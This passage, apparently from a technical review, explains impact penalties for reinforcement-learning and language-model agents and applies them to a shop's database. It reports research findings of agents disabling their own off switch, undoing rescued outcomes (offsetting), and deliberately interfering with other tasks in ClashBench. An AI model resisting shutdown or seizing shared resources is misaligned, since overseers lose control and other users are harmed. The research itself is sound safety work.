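Here Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued goal i as well as possible. The no-op is the action of doing nothing. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the sum of the Q_i for the no-op, so that the units of the goals don't matter, and then subtract λ times the result from the task reward.

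Suppose the robot has one auxiliary goal for each of the four states, and each goal gives a reward of 1 when a step ends in its state. The values of Q_i are then the numbers in the table above. Walking around has a penalty of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.38, and breaking the vase has a penalty of 1 + 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.1 = 2.09. Dividing these by 3.61, the total value of doing nothing, gives scaled penalties of about 0.11 and 0.58.

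The goals can be random. Turner and colleagues argue that an action that spoils many arbitrary goals probably also spoils the one the designer wanted but failed to specify. Some single goals distinguish harmful actions better than others. With only the goal of reaching "right, intact", the unscaled penalties are 0.1 for walking around and 0.9 for breaking the vase. With only the goal of reaching "right, broken", they are 0.09 and 0.1, so the penalty hardly separates the two actions.

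The absolute value makes the penalty cover gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent about to be switched off could increase its ability to pursue almost any goal by disabling the switch, and a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage this. But Krakovna and colleagues point out in their 2018 paper that penalizing gains can also discourage useful changes.

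### Keeping later tasks possible

The third measure is based on the idea that side effects matter because they can interfere with later tasks. A broken vase, for example, matters because somebody may later want to put flowers in it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the agent extra reward for leaving the world in a state from which it could complete an unknown future task. Each possible task is to reach a particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal.

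In the simplest version, the bonus at the end of the current task is β times the average reachability of all states. This bonus can reward the agent for interfering with other people. If someone is eating, for example, future tasks that involve the food will soon be impossible, so the agent can earn a larger bonus by taking the food away.

To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary reference agent that did nothing during the current task. Both then set out for the goal of the future task, and the agent earns the reward only when both have arrived. In an environment without randomness, the bonus is

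bonus = β × average over goals of min(reach(s, goal), reach(b, goal))

An agent can't increase this bonus by preserving something that would have been lost anyway, because the reference agent can't reach it.

For the robot, the average is 0.9025 if it stays put, 0.855 if it walks around and 0.4275 if it breaks the vase. The two crossings therefore lose 0.0475 and 0.475 compared with staying put, exactly the penalties from relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues show that the two measures always create the same incentives in environments without randomness. (While the task is still running, the bonus counts only with a weight of 1 − γ, which represents the chance that the task ends at that moment.)

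### What the agent's effects are compared with

All these measures need a baseline, and researchers have tried three main ones. The starting state is the simplest, but using it penalizes the agent for changes that others cause. If a visitor breaks the vase while the robot stands still, relative reachability gives the robot a penalty of 0.475, the same as if it had broken the vase itself. The robot therefore has a reason to stop the visitor, which might be welcome, but the same penalty would also lead it to stop a customer from eating dinner.

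The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the robot isn't penalized for the visitor's accident. But suppose its task is to catch the vase before the visitor breaks it, and it must stay in the room afterward. In the baseline, the vase is broken. If the robot succeeds, getting to "left, broken" would take it two steps instead of none, so it receives a penalty of 0.19/4 = 0.0475 at every step while the vase survives. Once it has collected its reward, it can end the penalty by breaking the vase and returning to the left, which researchers call offsetting. Without the discount for delay, relative reachability wouldn't penalize the rescue, because every state would still be reachable.

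The third option, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. After the robot has caught the vase, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so the robot receives no further penalty and has no reason to break it. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, nothing has broken when the step ends, and by the time the vase lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent is not penalized. To catch such effects, Turner and colleagues predict what would happen if the agent acted and then did nothing for several more steps, and compare that with doing nothing throughout. This requires a model of the environment.

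Even with such predictions, an agent may fail to prevent a problem that it could easily avoid. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go to a store, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise measure penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door afterward doesn't reduce the penalty, because by then the vase will break by default. In the inaction baseline, the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

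The 2018 paper recommends the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting, while the 2020 paper recommends a baseline of inaction from the start to catch delayed effects. Closing the door and breaking the rescued vase both cancel a consequence of the agent's own earlier action. They differ in that saving the vase was the purpose of the task, while letting in the wind was an accident. The baseline alone doesn't capture this difference, so it is hard to see how a better baseline could solve both cases.

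Doing nothing can also be dangerous. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) give the example of an agent driving a car. A stepwise baseline might make letting go of the wheel look like the least disruptive choice. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) note that on a winding road, doing nothing always leads to a crash. The agent could therefore spill coffee all over the car without a penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

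### Results in grid worlds

Researchers first tested these measures in small simulated grid worlds. In the 2018 experiments, an agent in a sushi restaurant could take a dish off a conveyor belt before a customer got it. In a second world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, and could then put it back on the belt. In a third, taking the shortest route to the goal meant pushing a box into a corner, from which the agent could never retrieve it.

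Krakovna and colleagues scored the best behavior as 1 and the unwanted behavior as 0. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 in the restaurant because the agent took the sushi. With the inaction baseline, discounted relative reachability scored 0 in the second world because the agent put the vase back. The older penalty for making the baseline unreachable scored 0 in the third world with every baseline. With the stepwise inaction baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both did well in all three worlds.

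The researchers tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one with the best score, which included a measure of the side effect. The experiments therefore show that a suitable weight existed, but not that a designer could have found it without knowing which side effect to look for.

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested agents in five worlds, including one that tested whether an agent would disable its own off switch. An agent using attainable utility preservation with stepwise inaction passed all five tests. An agent using relative reachability with its original inaction baseline failed two, because it disabled the off switch and put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also have passed with their baseline and a penalty for gains in reachability, so the result is better evidence for those two choices than for measuring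 side effects by goals instead of states. The agent that passed had a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned without a model disabled the off switch.

The random goals worked surprisingly well. The main experiments used 30, but five were enough in the world with the box. This supports the argument that a harmful action tends to affect many goals at once, at least in a world with a few dozen states.

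The 2020 experiments on future tasks added worlds in which an agent collected coins and could trap two or three boxes on the way. This time, Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest weight that still let the agent complete its task, a method that doesn't require knowing the side effect. The table gives the average number of unwanted actions per run.

| Extra reward | Taking sushi | Breaking vase | Trapping box | Trapping two boxes | Trapping three boxes |
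|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks, inaction baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks, inaction baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method with a baseline prevented unwanted actions in every case it could compute, but it ran out of memory in the world with three boxes. Relative reachability compares every state with every other, so doubling the number of states quadruples the comparisons. A neural network that estimated the values could handle the three-box world, though the agent still trapped about one box per run. These results explain much of the interest in approximate methods.

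### SafeLife

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) notes that earlier work on side effects mostly used simple grid worlds. SafeLife, a benchmark from Wainwright and Eckersley, is much harder. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid come alive or die depending on their neighbors, so a small disturbance can spread in complicated ways. An agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. The benchmark measures side effects by how badly the agent damages green patterns, which have no effect on its reward.

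To calculate this damage, a program runs the level once with the agent and once without it. It then measures how far cells would have to move to turn one result into the other. The agent doesn't receive this score during training.

Wainwright and Eckersley tested a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives results for some of the penalty weights they tried. Both scores are fractions of the maximum possible on each level.

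| Task | Weight of penalty | Task score | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, static levels | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Building, static levels | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Building, static levels | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Removing, static levels | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Removing, static levels | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Removing, static levels | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Removing, levels with random growth | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
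| Removing, levels with random growth | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Removing, levels with random growth | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

On static levels, a penalty weight of 1 reduced the damage by 30 to 40% and lowered task performance relatively little. On levels with random growth, the same weight reduced the agent's task score by more than half. These levels contain yellow patterns that grow by themselves, and a weight of 0.5 increased damage to them from 0.09 to 0.91 because the agent destroyed new growth to return the level to its starting state. In a separate test where the agent only had to find the exit, a weight of 0.1 reduced its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage.

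*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number as large as possible. The goal therefore contained no information about which patterns people wanted to keep.

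On three building tasks, the agent's side effects were 27.8%, 63% and 39% as large as those of an agent without the penalty. It earned less reward than that agent on the second task and 11% more on the third, where the levels had random growth. On a fourth task, which involved removing patterns, the penalty prevented only about a quarter of the side effects. An agent penalized for every changed cell had much smaller side effects on the fourth task and smaller ones on the second, but it earned less reward on both. On the third task, it usually earned no reward.

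These are fairly good results for a method that had previously worked only in worlds with a few dozen states, but they depended on details that the researchers couldn't fully explain. One auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, the opposite of what Turner and colleagues had found in 2019. If the penalty's weight was too high, the agent stopped moving. The main tests also used the same levels as training, so they don't show how well the agents would behave in new ones. In a separate test where every run used a new level, the penalty still reduced side effects, but agents generally caused more of them when training covered more levels.

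### Other people's prospects

Relative reachability, attainable utility and future tasks all measure what the acting agent could still do. An agent that takes the only key to a building can still get in, so it may receive a very low penalty even if everyone else is locked out. Amodei and colleagues had already pointed out that side effects are a stand-in for harm to others, and that there is no reason to prevent a side effect everyone likes.

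Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, count the effects on others directly. At the end of its task, the agent receives an additional reward based on how much others can expect to achieve from then on:

final reward = α₁ × own reward + γα₂ × sum over V of P(V) × V(final state)

Each V is a possible description of how much someone else could achieve from a given state, and P(V) is its probability. The coefficients α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and other people's prospects, respectively. In a more cautious version, the agent earns nothing for making others better off than they were at the start, but still loses reward for making them worse off.

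Another version covers agents that work at the same time. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes a tool from a shed and carries it for its whole shift, although it needs the tool only briefly. The tool is undamaged, but others have to wait for it. In this version, this contention lowers the acting agent's reward because the delay reduces the other agents' rewards.

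The test used a small world where two agents each had to make a box in a factory with only one key. Each step carried a one-point penalty. The learning agent's own reward had a weight of 1, and the other agent followed fixed rules.

| Weight on the other agent | Behavior of the learning agent | Its own reward | The other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
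| Between 1/90 and 1 | Uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. If the learning agent returns the key, it loses one point and the other agent gains 90, so returning it is worthwhile when the weight exceeds 1/90. If it lets the other agent go first, it loses eight points and the other agent gains eight, so the weight must exceed 1. A very small weight was enough to prevent the worst outcome.

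A high weight can also cause problems. In another example, one agent has a garden on the shortest path to an exit and strongly dislikes people walking through it. When the learning agent gives the gardener's interests ten times the weight of its own, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, and a third agent then has to take the longer path.

In these experiments, the learning agent had accurate information about what the others wanted. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to obtain this information in realistic settings, or how to compare different people's rewards when they are on different scales. Attainable utility preservation avoids the first problem by using random goals, but it measures the acting agent's own ability to achieve them.

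### A penalty for language-model agents

In the experiments so far, agents learned from scratch with the penalty as part of their reward. A company that deploys a language-model agent usually starts with a trained model and can't calculate what it could still achieve from every state. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to this situation. They replace the values Q_i with scores from any set of reviewers, which could be smaller language models or simple programs:

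Δ(s, a) = sum over i of |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

Here q_i(s, a) is reviewer i's score for action a, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing or asking a person. The software then chooses the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is.

Suppose five reviewers score the baseline 9, 9, 8, 9 and 8, and score a more tempting action 7, 9, 5, 9 and 8. The penalty Δ for the tempting action is 2 + 3 = 5. If the agent rates the tempting action's usefulness at 8 and the baseline's at 5, the software chooses the tempting action when λ is below 0.6 and the baseline otherwise.

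This formula measures how differently the reviewers rate two actions, not how the actions differ in what they make possible. A reviewer can object to an action that leaves every option open, or overlook one that closes many of them. The absolute value is also harder to justify here, because it penalizes an action for differing from the baseline even when the reviewers consider that action more honest.

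Overman and Bayati's main addition is a method for adjusting the weight λ during use. The operator chooses an acceptable average loss α, and after each step the software observes the actual loss, a number between 0 and 1, and updates the weight:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a full loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. Suppose the tempting action in the example always causes a loss of 1, and λ starts at 0.59. The software chooses the action, and λ rises to 0.68. It then chooses the baseline for nine steps, which brings λ back to 0.59, and the cycle repeats. The agent therefore causes harm in exactly one step out of ten.

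The general result follows from adding up the updates. After T steps, with a starting weight of λ₀ and a final weight of λ_T,

average loss = α + (λ_T − λ₀) / (ηT)

If the baseline is harmless and the reviewers always score other actions at least slightly differently, a high enough λ makes the software choose the baseline every time. λ therefore can't keep rising, and the last term shrinks as T grows. This holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. But the term may shrink slowly. If λ rose from 0 to 0.8 over 100 steps with η = 0.1, the average loss would be eight percentage points above the target.

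Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was, and five reviewers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the actions for concerns such as honesty and harm. The baseline was the available action with the fewest ethical violations. The loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the agent wasn't penalized for violations it couldn't avoid. The table gives the averages for one game, based on ten runs of 100 steps.

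| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the baseline | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates were close to their targets. With a target of 15%, the agent earned about as much reward as it did with no penalty and committed about 40% fewer violations. Stricter targets reduced its reward, although it varied enough between runs that small differences mean little.

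The experiment tests the adjustment better than it tests the reviewers' ability to foresee harm. Separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations for every available action. The software used these counts to choose the baseline and calculate the loss, so a violation missing from the counts would probably be missing from the results too. Software with such counts could also avoid excess violations without reviewers by always choosing the baseline.

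In ordinary use, an operator may learn about a loss much later or never. Overman and Bayati prove that a limited delay or random errors in reported losses weaken the guarantee only moderately. They also warn that the method controls a long-run average and is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. In the example with the tempting action, the software returns to the harmful choice after nine quiet steps. An operator might accept this for small lies in a game, but not for outages.

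### Few tests on software agents

Researchers seem to have very rarely tested impact measures on language-model agents. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) review related work and find that researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects through evaluations such as *SABench*, which counts unauthorized writes. Other benchmarks in their review check a database for unintended changes after the agent has finished, or use a language model to imitate the tools so that risky actions have no real consequences. These evaluations can show how often agents cause side effects, but not whether a penalty would have prevented them.

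Kovalenko and Redchych instead attach a declaration to each tool, stating whether it only computes, reads, writes or makes an irreversible change, and which resources it touches. A program can then replay an agent's actions and find unconfirmed deletions, repeated writes and unnecessary reads. This requires no baseline state or estimate of what remains possible, but it depends on the declarations being complete. When the researchers trained small models on such records, the models learned to make fewer calls even with unfamiliar tools, but the habit of asking before an irreversible action carried over only partly.

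## Type, cost and impact compared on the same actions

Researchers have tested cost estimates and impact measures on different problems, so the published results aren't directly comparable. For example, SafeLoad's scores are for queries that run out of memory, while attainable utility preservation's are for damaged patterns in a game. But a reader can work out by hand how each method would score the same few actions.

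### Six actions and their harm

The comparison covers three kinds of harm. Delay to others is the time the action adds to all other users' requests. Wasted money is the amount by which the action's price exceeds the value of its result. A lasting loss is a loss of data or options that nobody can restore.

Suppose the shop's agent takes six actions in one day. The production server can handle 100 requests a second and is receiving 95, and a separate copy of the database is idle.

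| Action | Delay to others | Money wasted | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one order by its number on the production server | About 4 seconds in total | None | None |
| Run the join on the idle copy | None | None | None |
| Run the same join on the production server | About 240 hours in total | None directly | None in the database |
| Make the same five-cent call to a paid service 10,000 times | None | About $500 | None |
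| Delete the table of product reviews, which has no backup | None | None | All the reviews |
| Run the $200 monthly sales report on the idle copy | None | None, because the report is worth more | None |

The 240 hours come from the queueing example, in which the join delayed about 57,000 requests by an average of 15 seconds. Only the production join, the repeated calls and the deletion do serious harm.

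### How each method scores them

The scores in the next table are an illustration derived from the definitions, and no experiment has tested them. They rest on these assumptions:

- The type rule allows reads and approved tools, but requires confirmation for deletions.
- The cost estimate covers one action at a time, in processor time or dollars, and is accurate.
- The version with load converts that estimate into a predicted delay to other users.
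- Both impact measures compare the action with doing nothing. They describe the world by the shop's data, its bank balance and the server's queue, and they have correct predictions of how each action changes these.
- The auxiliary goals for attainable utility are tasks of the agent's own, such as answering other questions from the database.

| Action | Type | Cost estimate | Estimate plus load | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
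|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Low | Low | Low | Near zero | Near zero |
| Join on idle copy | Low | **High** | Low | Near zero | Near zero |
| Join on production server | Low | **High** | **High** | Very low | Very low |
| Repeated paid calls | Low | Low for each call | Low | Moderate in total | Moderate in total |
| Deletion | **High** | Low | Low | **High** | **High** |
| Monthly report | Low | **High** | Low | Moderate | Moderate |

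The type rule flags only the deletion. The cost estimate flags both joins and the report, but only the production join is harmful. Adding the load removes those two false alarms because the copy is idle. Both impact measures give the deletion a high score, since it rules out every state and every goal that requires the reviews. Spending gets a moderate score because the shop can't use the money for anything else, but this is true of the useful report as well as the useless calls.

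No single method separates the three harmful actions from the rest. A rule on deletions, a forecast of delay and a spending cap would together separate them, but these six cases are weak evidence for that combination because they could easily have been chosen to fit it. Changing the details of the cases would be a better test.

### Changing the details

Cost estimates miss quick deletions, and PostgreSQL doesn't produce an estimate for a command that drops a table. If the agent instead removed 50 million rows with a DELETE query, the estimate would be high and a cost ceiling would probably block the query. But a query that corrected a spelling mistake in all 50 million rows would also have a high estimate, because the estimate depends on how many rows the database must process. It doesn't account for whether the data can be recovered.

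Relative reachability does better here, and it also improves on the type rule in one respect, because it accounts for whether a deletion can be undone. If the reviews had a backup, the operation would still be a deletion, but an hour's work would make the states containing the reviews reachable again, so the penalty would be smaller.

Its low score for the overload depends on the discount for delay. After the production join, the agent's next query might wait half a minute, and the queue takes about ten minutes to clear. With a discount of 0.99 per minute, a state loses 0.5% of its reachability if it becomes half a minute further away, and 10% if it becomes ten minutes further away. Deleting a table removes all of the affected states' reachability. A discount of 0.9 per minute raises the loss for a ten-minute delay to 65%, but a state an hour away then has a reachability of only 0.002 even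 without the overload, so permanently destroying an hour's work would add little to the penalty. Without a discount, an overload that can clear has no penalty.

A more detailed description of the world could also change the result. If the description listed every order, the orders that customers abandoned at noon would exist in the inaction baseline but not after the join, so reachability would fall. But if it also listed every line in the server's log, even the harmless lookup would count as irreversible. The designer has to decide which records matter, which is much of the problem impact measures were meant to solve.

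Money is the one consequence that both traditions handle similarly. Each of the 10,000 calls costs five cents, so a filter that checks calls individually will allow them all, whether it uses the price or a stepwise impact penalty. A learning agent adds up its penalties, which has much the same effect as a budget. The useful report also carries a penalty, but it earns a task reward that the repeated calls don't, so a designer who sets that reward correctly can distinguish the report from the calls.

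### Whose prospects count

The production join has a very low attainable-utility score mainly because the score is based on the agent's goals. The join delays the agent's next query by half a minute, while the customers bear almost all of the 240 hours. The future-task measure from Krakovna and colleagues also leaves out the customers, although their purchases are the future tasks that matter most to the shop.

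Yang, Cakmak and colleagues study this gap in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025). In one example, which is close to contention, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, making it harder for the rest of the team to meet. They argue that reachability measures and attainable utility preservation can show no change in such cases, because a state can remain reachable even when a bystander can no longer bring it about.

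They measure that ability with effective empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions over some period and the state at the end of it. In other words, it is how much the person's choices reveal about what happens next. An assistant disempowers a bystander if

bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant > 0

where both values are totals over a whole run and the reference assistant might, for example, act at random.

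Yang and colleagues used small grid worlds where an assistant moved boxes to help one user while a bystander pursued other goals. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. The rate changed a lot with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, and a more capable assistant didn't always do more harm. However, the bystanders followed fixed rules and couldn't adapt as people would.

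In the shop, empowerment would fall if payments failed but not if they were slow. A customer who is equally likely to buy or leave has one bit of empowerment when checkout works, because the choice determines whether an order exists. If every payment times out, there is no order either way, and the customer's empowerment is zero. If the payment goes through 15 seconds late, empowerment measured over a minute is still one bit.

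Adding other people's rewards to the objective is more direct, but requires a decision about how to combine them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues illustrate this with agents who take turns playing with a doll. An agent that maximizes the average outcome leaves the doll near most of the others. One that protects the worst-off leaves it where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible, and one that only avoids making anyone worse off doesn't move it. In the database case, an average over thousands of shoppers would give little weight to one accountant whose report fails.

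*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) has the agent estimate what others want by projecting its own rewards onto them, which could go badly wrong if they have different goals. Contention is an unusually easy case because the operator can safely assume that no customer wants to wait, even without knowing what each one hopes to buy.

### Is the comparison a fair one?

One could object that impact penalties and cost estimators do different jobs, so it makes little sense to ask which is better. An impact penalty, such as the one from Krakovna and colleagues, specifies what to count but needs a separate model to predict the states. A cost estimator is such a model for one kind of consequence, and it doesn't specify how bad that consequence is.

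The objection is right about the definitions, and it also shows that the table of scores is unfair, because the impact measures were given correct predictions of every consequence, which no operator has. But operators deploy whole systems, each with a rule for what counts and a way to forecast it, and two such systems can be compared on the same actions.

General forecasts of the effects of an agent's actions are still unreliable. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which a language model predicts the consequences of a proposed action before it runs. In office-style tasks, blocking actions based on these predictions improved all four agents' compliance with the rules by about 3 to 10 points out of 100, but it used 6.3 times as many tokens on average, and two of the agents completed noticeably less of their work.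 In simulated household tasks, the results were mixed.

The researchers separately tested seven models on recorded runs. Several found far fewer of the risky actions when they had to predict further ahead, though their overall accuracy, which depends mostly on the harmless actions, stayed fairly stable.

The improvement in compliance may not have come from foresight either. When Zhao and colleagues replaced one agent's predictions with irrelevant text, its compliance score was 3.5 points higher than with the real predictions, while task completion fell by 10.5 points. Interrupting an agent can apparently make it safer even if the text it sees is irrelevant. They also tried running each action in an isolated sandbox first, and later violations still occurred. For the shop, a sandbox would have a more basic flaw, which is that no customers use it, so the join would run there for 30 seconds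 without delaying anyone.

A forecast of running time covers much less than a general forecast, but it is easier to correct. The database can measure the true running time as soon as a query finishes, whereas a company may not discover for months that an agent deleted something it needed.

### Predicting how queries slow each other

A cost estimate can predict harm only if it includes the effect on other users. One way to include this effect is to adjust the time for each basic operation, as Wu's thesis does. Wu and colleagues suggested in 2014 that their ranges of likely running times could account for interference in the same way.

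Iconq, the predictor in *Improving DBMS Scheduling Decisions with Fine-grained Performance Prediction on Concurrent Queries* (Wu, Markakis and colleagues, 2025), learns the interference from past workloads instead. It is a neural network that processes the list of overlapping queries in both directions, one to capture how earlier queries affect a given query and the other to capture the effect of later arrivals. Iconq can therefore predict how long a new query will take and how much it will slow the queries already running.

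Their scheduler calculates the second quantity as

added delay = sum over running queries j of (T_j with the new query − T_j without it)

where T_j is the predicted running time of query j. Suppose three queries would take 40, 60 and 100 seconds by themselves, and 55, 70 and 130 seconds alongside the join. The added delay is 15 + 10 + 30 = 55 seconds. This has the same form as an impact penalty with a baseline of doing nothing, although the paper presents it as a scheduling score.

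The scheduler adds the new query's own expected slowdown to its score and subtracts a credit for the time it has already waited. It considers only queries that would not benefit from waiting for one of the next two running queries to finish, and starts the one with the lowest score. On a workload based on film data, this reduced the average time from arrival to completion in PostgreSQL by 16%, or by 28% excluding queries that ran alone.

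Iconq's median q-error was 1.5 to 2.4 times lower than those of the other predictors, and its advantage was larger for the hardest queries. Stage, the Redshift predictor, was the least accurate, and in this test it ignored what else was running. Iconq also stayed accurate with more than 20 queries running at once after training on fewer than ten at once. This is fairly direct evidence that including the load improves a forecast, at least for queries that compete with one another.

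The shop's problem differs from the one Wu and colleagues studied, which involved analytical queries rather than checkouts. Their scheduler also immediately starts any query that it expects to take less than five seconds. They found that load hardly affects such queries, and a prediction would itself take 10 to 100 milliseconds. Starting them immediately is sensible for reports, but an agent could send thousands of small queries without the scheduler scoring them.

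The sum also leaves out customers who haven't arrived yet. When the join starts on the production server, about 19 requests are in the system, and delaying each by 30 seconds adds up to 570 seconds. The total delay is about 855,000 seconds, so a sum over running requests would include less than 0.1% of it.

### A penalty on lost capacity

A combined method would use an impact measure's comparison with inaction and a database's forecast of consumption. Suppose a query fully occupies a server for S seconds, while λ requests arrive each second and the server can handle μ. The queue grows to λS requests and then shrinks by μ − λ each second. Adding up the length of the queue over time gives

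predicted delay to others = λμS² / (2(μ − λ))

For the production join, S is 30, λ is 95 and μ is 100, which gives the 855,000 seconds, or about 240 hours. For the idle copy, λ is zero and so is the delay. (The formula is for queries much longer than an ordinary request. It ignores random bunching, which accounts for most of the delay from a ten-millisecond lookup.)

The operator can use this forecast to compare options. Suppose the answer to the manager's question is worth $50 today, and each hour that customers wait costs the shop $20 in lost sales.

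| Option | Value of answer | Other costs | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run on the production server now | $50 | $4,750 in lost sales | −$4,700 |
| Run on a rented copy now | $50 | $5 in rent | $45 |
| Run on the production server tonight | $30, because it is late | None | $30 |
| Refuse | None | None | $0 |

Renting a copy is the best choice, even though the query's type and cost are the same in the first three rows.

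The combination also carries over errors in the cost estimate and can magnify them. Because S is squared, an estimate that is 50 times too low makes the predicted delay 2,500 times too low. The join would then appear to take 0.6 seconds and cost the shop $1.90 in lost sales, so running it immediately would look like the best option, at $48.10. Errors in the load matter most near full capacity. If 98 requests arrived each second instead of 95, the delay would be 2.6 times as long.

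The operator must also decide whether benefits to some users can offset delays to others. A new query sometimes speeds up another one, for example by loading a table that both need. Wu and colleagues subtract such gains from the total, which makes sense if the aim is to finish all the work sooner. Counting only losses, as relative reachability does, would better protect the shop's customers, because a faster sales report doesn't help someone whose payment has failed.

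The full penalty would include delay, the price of paid calls and lasting loss. The price is easy to add, and a rule on deletions could substitute for a forecast of lasting loss until a better one exists. Overman and Bayati's penalty could include predicted delay as one of its scores, although they didn't test it on shared resources.

### The closest existing work

There doesn't appear to be a published test that compares cost estimates with impact measures on the same actions. The closest work is probably by Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClashBench*, who cite both the research on side effects and the research on sharing computing resources. They tested whether agents damage a task that is already running when they need the same resource. For a resource with a fixed capacity, a conflict exists if

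capacity used by the existing task + capacity needed by the new task > total capacity

The benchmark has 268 cases involving 55 types of resource, including database locks, memory, network ports and meeting rooms. The researchers confirmed that each new task worked when the resource was free, had problems while the existing task held it, and worked again once that task released it. This is good evidence that the resource caused the conflict.

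In 44.5% of runs across 17 models, the agent completed its own task but the existing task failed a separate health check. The figure was 54.5% for locks and reservations but only 13.9% when the tasks competed for capacity and slowed each other, the category most like the shop's join. Every case contained a conflict and the agents could stop other programs, so these figures don't estimate how often agents cause such damage in practice.

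The agents explicitly recognized the conflict in 65% of runs, and in 69% of those they deliberately interfered with the existing task. Asking them to avoid affecting other work reduced the rate of completed takeovers by only about six percentage points. An accurate forecast of harm may therefore achieve little if software simply shows it to the agent and lets the agent decide.

Xie and colleagues don't compare methods of predicting the damage, and a pass-or-fail health check can't measure a 15-second delay. But a comparison would need the kind of label that an independent check on other people's work provides.

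### A head-to-head test

Researchers could run such a test on a copy of a shop's database, with simulated customers and agents doing ordinary tasks. They would log each tool call with its arguments, price and query plan, along with the state of the data and the server load. Wu and colleagues recorded SafeLoad's cluster measurements once a minute, which would be too infrequent to capture an overload that builds up in seconds.

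The researchers could measure how much an action delays others by running the kind of replay proposed for SafeLoad with and without that action. Wu and colleagues tested SafeLoad by splitting the replay whenever a decision differed, so that the workload and the state of the cluster stayed the same. The shop's replay would also need simulated customers who give up after a long wait, because recorded traffic would keep arriving however long the wait was. Comparing the two databases afterward would reveal lasting losses, apart from the changes the user requested. People would have to judge whether the money was well spent.

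To choose which actions to replay, the researchers would need a quick method of finding likely culprits. Kalmegh, Babu and Roy (2017), in *Analyzing Query Performance and Attributing Blame for Contentions*, calculate how long a task takes to obtain each unit of a resource and compare this with the minimum:

slowdown = (actual time per unit − minimum time per unit) / minimum time per unit

If a disk can deliver 100 megabytes a second, each megabyte takes at least 0.01 seconds. A task that gets only 20 megabytes in a second takes 0.05 seconds per megabyte. The extra 0.04 seconds is four times the minimum, so the slowdown is 4. The method then divides this slowdown among the other tasks on the machine, other known causes and unknown causes. Kalmegh and colleagues warn against blaming a query just because it ran at the same time as a slow one, since the slow query may hardly have needed the resource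 they shared.

Some replays would have to remove all of an agent's calls together. Similarly, *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) considers side effects that occur only when several agents act at once, and penalizes the agents jointly.

Each method would then score every action using only information available before it ran.

| Method | Information it uses |
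|---|---|
| Type rule | Tool and operation |
| Cost estimate | Query plan or price |
| Estimate plus load | The same, and the current load |
| Interference forecast | Plans of all running queries, and expected arrivals |
| Relative reachability | Predicted state after acting and after doing nothing |
| Attainable utility, agent's goals | The same, and the agent's auxiliary goals |
| Attainable utility, customers' goals | The same, and goals such as a quick checkout |
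| Shuffled scores | None |

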